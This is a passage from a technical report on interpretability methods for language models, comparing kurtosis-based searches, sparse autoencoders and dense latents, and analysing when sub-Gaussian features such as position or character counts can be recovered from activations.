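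If 2% of the tokens in a whole corpus were numbers and the projection were zero on the rest, κ for these coordinates would be about +47 for even versus odd, +72 for a coordinate on a circle and +87 for the line (own arithmetic). A search for heavy tails could therefore find them, as it could the months of the year. A quantity that has a value at every token has no such zeros to raise its κ.

### Counting characters in a line

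The number of characters since the last line break is one such quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how long the current line is, how long lines usually are, and whether the next word will fit.

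To test this, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can fit this well even if the representation of the count does not lie on a line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. Ten sparse features cover the curve, each responding to a range of counts, with about two active at a time. The ranges widen as the count grows.

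Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. Along a line, 150 values would have to be very close together or spread over a huge range of magnitudes. A curve can keep neighbouring values apart without making any activation vector very long. A curve also lets the network compare two quantities by rotating one onto the other, which is impossible in one dimension.

Deleting the six-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In one prompt, replacing the part of the activation in this subspace with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

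A search based on κ could easily miss the linear projection of the count, even though the projection is so accurate. Within a line the count is roughly uniform, but low counts occur in every line and high ones only in wide lines. If each width contributes equal amounts of text, the count has κ of about 0.04 overall (own arithmetic, ignoring word boundaries). It is still clearly not Gaussian, because its skewness is about 0.9.

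Other directions in the subspace may not help much. A simplified example is a closed curve in six dimensions, made of three circles of equal size with periods of one, one half and one third of the range. If all counts are equally common, any direction within a single circle has κ = −1.5. The most obvious direction for picking out one region of the curve, which adds the three waves so that they peak together, has κ of only about +0.4 (own derivation).

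A sparse feature responds much more selectively than a projection because its encoder sets low values to zero. If a feature is active on a fifth of the counts and its positive activations are uniformly distributed, its κ is about +4.4 (own arithmetic). The same curve can therefore have sub-Gaussian or nearly Gaussian projections and super-Gaussian sparse features.

### Position in the document

When a network represents both a continuous quantity and a detector for part of its range, a kurtosis search can rank the detector far above the quantity. Token position is an example. Suppose every document fills a context of 1,024 tokens. If the network stores position along a line, the projection onto that line has κ = −1.2. If the network also has a separate direction for a yes/no feature that marks the first 10 tokens, that feature is on for about 0.98% of tokens and has κ of about 97.

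A search that maximises κ would move away from position and return the "early in the document" detector. Maximising |κ| instead would change little, because a direction that takes only 11% of its variance from that detector and the rest from Gaussian noise has the same |κ| as a perfectly isolated position direction. The detector is a poor substitute for position, since it predicts only about 3% of the variance in position (own arithmetic).

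Liu and Han, who cut their documents at 1,024 tokens, list components that fit this account. One in layer 9 of GPT-2, which annotators labelled "Early Doc Position", has κ = 11. Another, in the Qwen model, responds to the start of an article after its title and has κ = 12. Liu and Han also analyse a paragraph that contains the word "bank" four times. The first "bank" is the paragraph's fifth word, and components for early positions are among its five strongest in five of the six GPT-2 layers shown. They are not among the five strongest for the three later uses of "bank" in any of these layers.

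A noise-free yes/no feature with κ = 11 would be on for about 6% of tokens, or the first 64 of 1,024 (own arithmetic). Liu and Han did not test whether these models also have a linear position direction that ICA missed. The second annotator described the GPT-2 component as responding to the beginning of a word early in the document, so it may not represent only position. The search may have found the detector instead of position, but these results do not establish that.

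Liu and Han's annotators could not interpret the component with κ = −1.1. It might also represent position along a line, since its κ is close to that of a uniform variable. Many other distributions have κ near −1.1 too, but a plot of the component's score against token position would quickly show whether it tracks position.

### Whether a curved quantity is one feature

If a quantity lies on a circle or a curve, no single direction represents it. One might argue that a search for single directions misses nothing here, because there is no single-direction feature to find.

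Engels and colleagues define a feature in a way that supports the premise. Under their definition, a single feature can have several dimensions, as long as no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would usually count as two features. The circle formed by the days of the week counts as one, because its two coordinates depend on each other. When one is at its maximum, the other must be near zero.

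The argument is right that it makes no sense to ask for the "correct" direction in such a plane. When the days are equally common, every direction has the same κ, so kurtosis-based ICA has no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another and might return a different pair on each run (own inference). An annotator shown a component that is high around Tuesday and low around the weekend could reasonably fail to name it.

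But the search still misses the plane. If every direction in it has κ = −1.5, a search that maximises κ avoids them all, and the network uses the plane whether or not the search finds it. The plane as a whole is also far from Gaussian. After whitening, the average of r⁴ is 8 for a two-dimensional Gaussian and 4 for a circle (own arithmetic). The objection also doesn't apply to a quantity that lies along a line.

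A method that favours heavy tails can recover a curved quantity in pieces, as a set of sparse detectors. Gurnee and colleagues found ten such detectors, which were enough to rebuild the curve of character counts closely. Somebody still has to notice that the pieces belong together, and Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax".

How much the pieces leave out depends on the quantity. If Gupta and colleagues are right about days of the week, seven detectors, one per day, would describe nearly everything except the order of the days. Among tokens that name a day, a clean detector for one day has κ of about +2.2 (own calculation), although it needs more than the two dimensions in which the days form a circle.

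The model's computation uses the order of the character counts. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions for the two quantities have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. One of these heads rotates the curves that represent the two quantities so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width. The head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. A list of ten separate detectors would not show this rotation.

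## Dense latents in sparse autoencoders

Researchers found most of the directions in the last two sections by starting with a quantity in mind, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require. SAE training favours latents that are rarely active, but trained SAEs usually also contain some dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. It is hard to tell what dense latents represent from the text that activates them. Some researchers suspect that they are by-products of training and have tried to remove them. Others argue that they represent signals that are active in the model itself much of the time.

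### How training permits a dense latent

Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the latent values. Two newer designs control the number of active latents instead. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent's value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and is trained with a penalty proportional to L0, the average number of latents active per token.

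Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in a 2025 Google DeepMind research note why a penalty on L0 permits dense latents. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates. Ten latents that are each active on 5% of tokens add 0.5 to L0, as do one latent active on 41% of tokens and nine active on 1% each (own calculation). The penalty is the same in both cases, so training keeps a dense latent whenever it reduces reconstruction error enough. A similar argument applies to TopK SAEs.

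In 2024 comparisons, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents also tended to be less interpretable than others. The form of the sparsity penalty explains why training allows dense latents, but not what they represent.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training produces dense latents regardless of the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They then removed the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents from every activation and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and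 32,768 latents.

The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. Dense latents therefore depend on a particular part of the activations, and the optimiser doesn't produce them from just any data. Their number settled within roughly the first 100,000 steps and stayed stable with longer training.

A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports the same effect and also compares SAEs trained from different random seeds. Each run produced much the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents. The subspace therefore appears to be a property of the model, while the directions an SAE learns within it depend partly on chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a larger study of latents in general, similarly found that the latents that changed between runs lay in subspaces that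 recurred. However, most of those latents responded to rare surface patterns, so the study is only indirect evidence about dense latents.

The retraining experiment does not show what the dense subspace contains. The control matched the number of latents removed, but the dense latents probably accounted for much more of the variance (own inference). If a dense latent were only a sum of many rare features, removing its direction could also prevent a new dense latent from forming.

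### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i the score

sᵢ = the largest value of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other latents j

where e is a latent's encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and d is its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The score approaches 1 when another latent has nearly the opposite direction in both respects. (Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the SAEs contained no such duplicates.) Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two members of a pair are never active on the same token.

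An antipodal pair of latents represents a single signed axis. Latent values in these SAEs cannot be negative, so one latent activates for tokens on one side of the axis and the other for tokens on the opposite side.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when this split is optimal. Suppose the activations vary along only one line, with position x, and the SAE outputs the value b when no latent is active. Suppose also that the encoder is ideal and that training penalises the sum of latent values, as in the earliest SAEs. To reconstruct x, a latent must have the value |x − b|. If reconstruction is nearly perfect, the average penalty is therefore proportional to

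E|x − b|

which is lowest when b is the median of x. If more than half of the tokens share the lowest value, the median equals that value. All the other tokens then lie above it, and one latent is enough. If fewer do, and the same holds for the highest value, there are tokens on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions.

For example, if x takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, a single latent with b = −2 has an average value of 2, while a pair with b = 0 has a combined average of only 1.2 (own arithmetic). Dorrell proved that two latents are always enough on a line, so even a distant cluster of tokens does not require a third. In simulations, the switch from one latent to two matched the prediction.

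At most half of all tokens can lie above the median, and at most half below it, so in this theory neither latent in a pair is active on more than half of tokens. Dorrell writes that this matches the observations of Sun and colleagues, who describe dense latents as active on 10% to 50% of tokens but also mention earlier reports of latents active on more than 50%.

The type of penalty may account for those latents. If training penalises L0, the penalty for an active latent is the same whatever its value, so activating one lowers the loss only for tokens far enough from b. The best b is therefore the value with the most tokens close enough to leave both latents inactive. That value need not be the median, so one latent of the pair can be active on well over half of all tokens (own derivation).

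An antipodal pair of latents is weak evidence about a feature's excess kurtosis. In Dorrell's theory, Gaussian, uniform and Laplace projections all produce a pair because each has tokens on both sides of its median, yet their κ values are 0, −1.2 and +3. A noise-free balanced binary feature (κ = −2) needs only one latent, because b can equal one of its two values. Noise would spread the tokens around both values and bring back the pair (own derivation).

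Dorrell also extended the analysis to more dimensions, where the smallest number of latents that achieves the optimum depends on how many rays from b are needed to pass through all the data. On cross-shaped data, an SAE with room for 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. A circle can't be covered by a few rays. A dense feature that fills a plane might therefore appear as many latents, none of them especially dense (own inference), and a search for antipodal pairs would miss it.

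Dorrell attributes antipodal pairs to the SAE's objective, while Sun and colleagues treat them as evidence about the model. The two accounts are compatible because the activations contain a signed axis, and the SAE's non-negative code splits it into two latents.

### Allowing negative latent values

If non-negativity causes the split, an SAE with signed latents should avoid it. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) proposed such an SAE in *AbsTopK*. For each token, it keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In the main example, a single latent is positive for the word "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. A conventional SAE would either need a separate latent for each word or represent only one side of the contrast.

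Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. They also used the learned directions to steer models towards safer behaviour, and measured the effect on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Higher scores are better on both. The results for layer 18 of Qwen3-4B were:

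| Method | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| TopK SAE | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| AbsTopK SAE | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference between labelled group averages | 80.6 | 75.8 |

AbsTopK outperformed the other SAEs here by only about one to three points. It roughly matched the last method, which needs labelled examples of the concept.

These experiments concern the quality of signed latents in general, not just dense ones. Dorrell reports that the antipodal pairs of dense latents disappear with this kind of activation function, and credits the finding to Sun and colleagues. We would expect this from the theory.

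However, replacing a pair of latents with one signed latent removes only a dictionary entry. The two members of a pair are never active together, so they use at most one of the k places for any token, the same as a signed latent (own inference). A dense axis still appears in a token's code only when its value is among the k largest in magnitude, so AbsTopK also drops its moderate values.

### Six kinds of dense latent

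To find out what dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues examined SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. They devised an automatic test for each of six classes:

| Class | Test | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the projection and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4 in size |
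| Context binding | Share of changes in generated text that go in the intended direction when steering | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace (output entropy) | Share of the encoder direction in the ten directions that least affect the output scores | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful word | How well the distinction between content words and other words predicts whether the latent is active (AUC) | Above 0.75 |
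| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

Sun and colleagues chose the cut-offs for illustration and do not expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed two tests, they assigned it to the class whose test they trusted more.

The position test used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Latents that track the start of a sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks the researchers had inserted only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries. It makes sense for a model to keep such information active, since position is always relevant to what comes next. For example, the length of a sentence so far helps predict a full stop.

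Context-binding latents, the most unusual class, stay active over long stretches of text. The active member of a pair often changes when the subject changes, but the subjects a pair separates differ from one text to another. In one text, a pair from layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

The steering experiment tested whether these pairs affect what the model writes. Sun and colleagues gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens and had it continue the text three times: once without steering and once steered towards each member of the pair. To steer, they removed the pair's subspace and added one member's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in that text. Another language model judged which member's examples the continuation resembled more. For several pairs, steering reliably moved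 the continuation towards the intended subject.

For the 11 pairs with the strongest results, the judge rated the comparison unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the axis works like a register, a place where the model records which of the current subjects is active. They accept that it might instead represent a general property too abstract for anyone to describe. In either case, looking for a single fixed meaning in the top examples from many different texts would fail.

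The nullspace class involves directions that have little direct effect on the output. The model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token, and the components along these directions contribute almost nothing to the scores. A signal along such a direction can still affect the prediction, because the model rescales each activation by its overall size before the multiplication. A larger signal therefore shrinks the activation's other components, which flattens the scores and makes the prediction less certain.

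At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed the nullspace test, but 75% of these were dense, and those dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents in that SAE. Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing individual latents' directions from the activations. The combined activity of one antipodal pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, and removing the pair's axis lowered the entropy. The effect shrank considerably when they held the rescaling factor fixed, which is consistent with the proposed mechanism. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so the class probably contains several different signals.

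Alphabet latents promote or suppress many tokens that share a first letter. They concern the next token rather than the current one. At layer 25, 114 latents passed the test, and 21 of them were dense. Those 21 made up about 20% of all dense latents at that layer, which implies around 105 dense latents out of 16,384 (own arithmetic). Several latents corresponded to the same letter. For example, a latent for "c" in general was active on 14% of tokens, while one for words beginning with "cu" was active on 0.6%.

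The meaningful-word class contains latents whose activity depends on whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Sun and colleagues checked about 200,000 tokens from the Brown corpus, which contains American English text labeled by part of speech. The four parts of speech grouped together predicted the latents' activity better than individual parts of speech did, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. Because the predictor and the outcome are both binary here, the AUC is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, with predictor and outcome assigned as in the test (own derivation).

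Unlike the other classes, the principal-component class is defined by geometry rather than meaning. One antipodal pair in each layer reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance, and its latents are not readily interpretable. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a related workshop paper, describes dense latents in general as aligned with the main directions of variance. The later analysis supports this only in part, since most other dense latents had little of their length in even the top five of these directions.

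Together, the six classes cover less than half of all dense latents. The share is higher at layer 25, where the nullspace and alphabet classes alone could account for up to 60% if they do not overlap (this report's calculation). But a latent can pass the nullspace test without having a known function, so some labeled latents remain unexplained.

### The case for removing them

Smith and colleagues approached dense latents as a practical problem. They changed the JumpReLU penalty so that it grows faster for frequent latents. If pᵢ is the firing rate of latent i and p₀ is a chosen scale, the new penalty is proportional to the sum of

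pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀

over all latents. For rates far below p₀ the first term dominates and the penalty is much like the usual one. Above p₀ the second term dominates. With p₀ = 0.1, ten latents at 5% each have a total penalty of 0.75, while one at 41% and nine at 1% have a total of about 2.2 (own arithmetic). The two sets are no longer equivalent.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed nearly all the high-frequency latents and barely changed the distribution of the others. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

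Smith and colleagues scored interpretability automatically, as Cunningham and colleagues had, by testing how well a description of a latent predicts its activity. A plain average over latents showed no clear pattern. They argue that this average can mislead, because all of an SAE's uninterpretable content could be concentrated in a few constantly active latents. When they weighted each latent by how often it was active, the new penalty tended to score better than the standard one. In every SAE they examined in detail, more frequent latents scored lower on average, though the new penalty still left some latents that were both fairly frequent and interpretable.

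This is the main evidence against dense latents, but a low score can mean either that a latent represents nothing in particular or that the description failed to capture what it represents. The scoring method relies on finding one description that holds across many texts, which a context-binding latent would not have. It also scores each latent separately, although the meaning of an antipodal pair may be clear only from the contrast between its two latents (own inference).

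Smith and colleagues raise similar doubts themselves. They write that frequent latents may represent meaningful directions that nobody has yet interpreted, and they suspect that the penalty may simply split a frequent latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. One reader objected that dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace or of a frequently active multidimensional feature. In that case, splitting them would improve the SAE's scores but make it less faithful to the model. Smith and colleagues replied that this was plausible and that they had offered the penalty as a proof of concept.

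Sun and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. In their entropy and steering experiments, intervening on dense axes changed the model's behaviour, which is hard to explain if those axes are only artefacts of the SAE. But they expect some dense latents to be noisy sums of sparse features, and have no reliable way to tell these from genuinely dense features.

The sparsity level of the SAE may affect how many such sums appear. SAEs with a very low L0 do worse on practical tasks, although researchers often treat L0 as a neutral choice between sparsity and accuracy. When Smith and colleagues weighted latents by frequency, nearly all the SAEs they tested became less interpretable as L0 rose. Sun and colleagues used only one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer for most of their classification. They varied both for the principal-component latents, which neither disappeared nor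 became much more numerous.

Even where the dense subspace is real, the latents may not match the features inside it. Several dense latents are often active together, and the SAE can reconstruct their sum equally well from many different sets of directions. Sparsity normally helps determine which set the SAE learns, but it has little influence on latents that are active most of the time. In a possible example from Sun and colleagues, latents that track the distance from the last full stop also tend to track the distance from the last line break, so each may be a blend of the model's sentence and paragraph signals.

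### Activation and projection

Sun and colleagues' taxonomy gives densities, correlations and intervention effects for the labelled latents, but not kurtosis, which density alone does not determine. A dense latent also has two distributions whose kurtosis could be measured. Its activation is zero on every token where the latent is off, whereas the full projection onto its direction takes a value at every token and can be positive or negative. A kurtosis search uses the full projection.

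The two can have very different κ. In the following table, each member of an antipodal pair takes one half of a symmetric projection, with its threshold at the centre (own arithmetic):

| Full projection | κ of the projection | κ of each latent |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced binary, no noise | −2 | −2 |
| Balanced binary, Δ = 4 | −1.28 | −0.55 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.62 |
| Gaussian | 0 | +2.4 |
| Laplace | +3 | +10 |

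Higher thresholds widen the gap. A uniform projection with κ = −1.2 produces two latents with κ of about +5.3 if each is active on only the outermost 10% of tokens on its side. Subtracting one latent from the other gives a value that is zero for the middle 80% of tokens and has κ of about +2.1, so this doesn't recover the original shape either (own arithmetic). Someone who calculated kurtosis from an SAE's latent values could therefore classify a light-tailed axis as heavy-tailed.

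Sun and colleagues used the full projection in their position test for a related reason. They suspected that the direction carries positional information whether or not the latent exceeds its threshold.

The latents' labels give some idea of which projections might be sub-Gaussian, but the effect could be small. Suppose that position in a text is uniform and the rest of the projection is independent Gaussian noise. If the correlation between position and the projection is 0.4, position accounts for 16% of the variance and κ is −0.03. At a correlation of 0.8, κ is about −0.5. I calculated these values by treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one. Distance from the last full stop is less likely to have light tails because, like the character count in a line, it has more low values than high ones.

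Content words are a natural candidate for a balanced binary feature. If they make up half of all tokens, and the latent is active on 80% of them and inactive on 80% of the rest, the projection has κ of about −0.3 (own arithmetic, assuming Gaussian noise and a threshold halfway between the two groups). The estimate is positive for the alphabet latents. The dense ones that Sun and colleagues list are active on 11% to 16% of tokens, and a noise-free binary feature has κ of about +4.2 at 11% and +1.4 at 16%.

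A context-binding pair could have the lowest κ of all if its axis switches between two well-separated states and spends half the text in each. The steering results do not show whether it does. The projection might instead drift through intermediate values, or stay near zero whenever a text has only one subject.

Measuring the κ of these projections would also help with the dispute about noisy sums. A sum of independent rare features always has positive excess kurtosis, because each feature does. If the full projection onto a dense latent's direction had a clearly negative κ, the latent could not be such a sum (own derivation). It could still be a sum of rare features that exclude one another, as separate country features could add up to latitude. A κ slightly above zero would be harder to interpret, because a noisy sum and a real feature of variable strength can both produce it.

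## Searching for sub-Gaussian directions

Maximising κ leads a search away from light-tailed features, so the obvious alternative is to minimise it. Statisticians already do this to look for clusters in unlabelled data. *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data* (Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) gives the usual rule of thumb that minimising kurtosis finds clusters of roughly equal size, while maximising it finds outliers.

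### Minimum-kurtosis search

The search uses projections y = wᵀx of whitened activations x onto unit vectors w. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a random w and calculate κ.
2. Calculate the gradient, 4E[y³x], which points the way κ rises fastest.
3. Take a small step the opposite way and rescale w to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until κ stops falling.
5. Start again from other random vectors and keep the result with the lowest κ.

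To find a second direction, the researcher repeats the search among vectors at right angles to the first. Grozavescu and Girolami used five starts of 250 steps each. In their simulations with up to 48 dimensions, increasing the number of starts from 6 to 96 had no systematic effect on the direction found.

### The 21% condition

Peña and Prieto proved in 2001 that this search finds the direction separating two Gaussian clusters of the same shape if the smaller cluster holds more than about 21% of the data. A yes/no feature that fires at this same rate has zero κ.

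Alashwali and Kent give a short derivation, which rests on the fact that independent Gaussian noise weakens κ but cannot change its sign. In whitened data, the formula reduces to

κ(φ) = κ* cos⁴φ

where κ* is the value along the separating direction and φ is the angle from it. If κ* is negative, the lowest value is at φ = 0. If κ* is positive, the lowest value is 0, at right angles to the separating direction. Here are some values for clusters four standard deviations apart (own arithmetic):

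| Share of smaller cluster | κ at 0° | κ at 45° | κ at 90° | Where the minimum lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.28 | −0.32 | 0 | Separating direction |
| 30% | −0.74 | −0.18 | 0 | Separating direction |
| 21.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nowhere in particular |
| 10% | +1.78 | +0.45 | 0 | Any direction at right angles |

At 21.1%, κ is zero in every direction, so neither minimising nor maximising it reveals the clusters. Below that share, minimising κ leads to a direction of pure noise, while maximising it finds the clusters. The change is gradual. At 22%, the minimum is still in the right direction, but κ there is only −0.09, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

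According to *Some remarks on kurtosis projection pursuit for clustering* (Franceschini and Loperfido, 2026), the theory covers only two normally distributed clusters whose covariances are equal or proportional. With more clusters, heuristic arguments and limited evidence suggest that the method tends to detect just two.

### Extended infomax

A kurtosis search finds only light-tailed features if it minimises and only heavy-tailed features if it maximises. *Independent Component Analysis Using an Extended Infomax Algorithm* (Lee, Girolami and Sejnowski, 1999) presents a form of ICA that handles both at once by estimating from the data whether each component is sub-Gaussian or super-Gaussian and changing its update rule accordingly.

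The algorithm learns a square matrix W that turns each activation x into a list of components u = Wx. In its standard form, the update to W is proportional to

(I − E[K tanh(u)uᵀ] − E[uuᵀ]) W

where I is the identity matrix and K is a diagonal matrix with an entry k of +1 or −1 for each component. Each choice of k corresponds to an assumed distribution (own derivation). For k = −1, it is the Gaussian density multiplied by cosh u, which is an equal mixture of two Gaussian clusters centred at +1 and −1. This mixture has κ = −0.5. For k = +1, it is the Gaussian density divided by cosh u, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

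A wrong sign can make the correct answer unstable. Suppose that W already separates the features and a small error then mixes two of them slightly. The answer is stable if later updates shrink the error. A stability analysis by Cardoso and Laheld gives a sufficient condition, which for this algorithm is that kc must be positive for every component, where

c = E[sech²(u)] E[u²] − E[u tanh(u)]

and sech²(u) is the slope of tanh(u). The algorithm therefore sets k to the sign of c and recalculates it as W changes. For components with variance 1, c takes these values (own arithmetic):

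| Component | κ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced binary | −2 | −0.34 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.13 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| On for 21.1% of tokens | 0 | +0.04 |
| On for 1% of tokens | 95 | +0.87 |
| Balanced binary, but ±7 on one token in a thousand | +0.1 | −0.31 |

In the last row, a few outliers make κ positive but barely change c, because tanh levels off, so the algorithm still treats the component as sub-Gaussian. However, c misses a yes/no feature that is on for about 22.7% of tokens, because c is zero for that feature.

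Lee and colleagues report that the algorithm easily separated 20 sources with various distributions. In electrical recordings from the scalp, it separated eye blinks and line noise from weaker brain signals. Line noise is a good test of the sub-Gaussian setting because a pure sine wave has κ = −1.5. Lee and Sejnowski (1997), in *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources*, note that Girolami and Fyfe also derived the same learning rule from negentropy, a measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

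Like basic ICA, extended infomax returns only one component per dimension. It also has to estimate every entry of W, which is about 590,000 numbers for 768-dimensional activations.

### False minima in noise

Everything so far assumes the researcher knows the exact κ of each direction. In practice, the search estimates κ from a limited number of tokens and picks the lowest estimate among a huge number of directions. Some directions will have a low estimate by chance, and the search will find them.

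Grozavescu and Girolami studied this problem in simulated data, where a few dimensions carry the signal and all the others contain independent Gaussian noise. They proved that the search recovers the right direction if the number of samples N is at least of the order of

d/κ²

where d is the number of dimensions searched and κ is the value along the true direction. The bound leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. Roughly, the largest error over all directions in d dimensions is about √(d/N), and κ has to exceed it. This is a sufficient sample size, and Grozavescu and Girolami do not claim that it is necessary.

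They also measured how low κ gets in pure noise. In simulations with up to 252 dimensions and 25,600 samples, the lowest estimate they found was about

−6.36 √(d/N)

as long as this stayed above −1. (The simulations do not settle how it depends on d, because a logarithmic formula fitted almost as well.) The formula predicts the sample size at which false minima become as shallow as the true one. When N was below this value, some noise direction always had a lower estimate than the true direction. Once N was about 2.2 times as large, none did.

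If the formula holds in higher dimensions, false minima stop being deeper than the true one at roughly these sample sizes (own arithmetic, extrapolated well beyond the simulations):

| κ of the true direction | d = 768 | d = 2,304 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31,000 | 93,000 | 166,000 |
| −0.5 | 124,000 | 373,000 | 663,000 |
| −0.1 | 3.1 million | 9.3 million | 16.6 million |

Testing the result on fresh data reveals a false minimum but does not help the search find the true one. Grozavescu and Girolami added up to 240 dimensions of noise to a 16-dimensional problem. The noise left the information about the clusters unchanged, but the direction found became almost perpendicular to the true one, and its κ on new data was close to zero. The true direction ranked above the false one on a large enough second sample, but this did not help because the search on the first sample had never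 found the true direction.

Their remedy is to search only the dimensions that can contain signal, which they know from the measurement process. Nobody knows these dimensions for a language model, so a researcher would have to choose the subspace another way, for example by keeping the directions of greatest variance.

Grozavescu and Girolami also compared the two routes. When a weak signal halves in strength, finding it through its variance takes about 16 times as many samples, while finding it through κ takes up to 256 times as many. But the variance route works only if the feature adds enough variance to stand out, since the leading directions may not include it if other features vary more.

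### A thousand statements in 4,096 dimensions

With too few samples, a direction containing only noise can have an estimated κ of exactly −2, the minimum, even though its true κ is 0. Grozavescu and Girolami proved that such a direction exists if the number of samples N is even and there are at least N − 1 noise dimensions.

The reason is algebraic, and it applies to most real datasets as well as to Gaussian noise. Suppose we have a truth dataset of 1,000 statements with activations in 4,096 dimensions. We subtract the mean activation, label any 500 statements +1 and the others −1, and look for a vector whose dot product with each activation equals its label. This gives 1,000 linear equations, one of which is redundant because both sides sum to zero. With 999 equations and 4,096 unknowns, a solution exists unless some activations are combinations of others. Radojicic and colleagues cite a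 similar result for two-dimensional projections, which can reproduce any arrangement of N points when the data have at least N − 1 dimensions.

There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to split 1,000 statements in half. If half the statements are true, one of these splits separates true from false, and practically all the others are meaningless. Every split has a direction with an estimated κ of −2, so a minimum-kurtosis search does not favor the true-false split. Bimodal salience search has the same problem, since its loss is zero for all these splits.

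When there are fewer statements than dimensions, whitening the data first removes any information still in the raw data about which statements resemble each other. It places the statements at the corners of a regular simplex, where all points are equally far apart. Any 1,000 activations give the same shape, up to a rotation, provided they are not combinations of one another (own derivation).

The researcher therefore has to reduce the number of dimensions before searching. With 1,000 statements, the formula for false minima allows about 25 dimensions if truth has κ = −1, but only 6 if it has κ = −0.5 (own arithmetic). Keeping so few dimensions is reasonable only if truth is among the largest sources of variation, and in that case the top principal component may capture it without computing a fourth moment.

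### What efficient methods need

Even with enough data for the true direction to have the lowest κ, a computer search may still fail to find it. For a balanced binary feature in 768 dimensions, κ in a random direction averages about −0.00001 (own arithmetic), which is far smaller in magnitude than the standard error of 0.005 for a million independent tokens. A search that starts in a random direction therefore has almost no information about which way to move.

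Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, studied a method that needs no random starts. In their model, N samples in d dimensions are Gaussian in every direction except one. The projection onto that direction is the three-valued feature from earlier, nonzero on a fraction ρ (previously q) of samples. At ρ = 1, the feature is binary and balanced.

For data with variance 1 in every direction, the method calculates the matrix

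M = E[(‖x‖² − d + 1) xxᵀ] − 3I

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and E is the average over samples. It then returns the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. With unlimited data, this eigenvalue would equal the feature's κ and all the others would be zero (own derivation). A light-tailed feature therefore has a negative eigenvalue. Mao and Wein adapted the method from earlier work, and subtracting 3I was essential for recovering a feature with ρ = 1.

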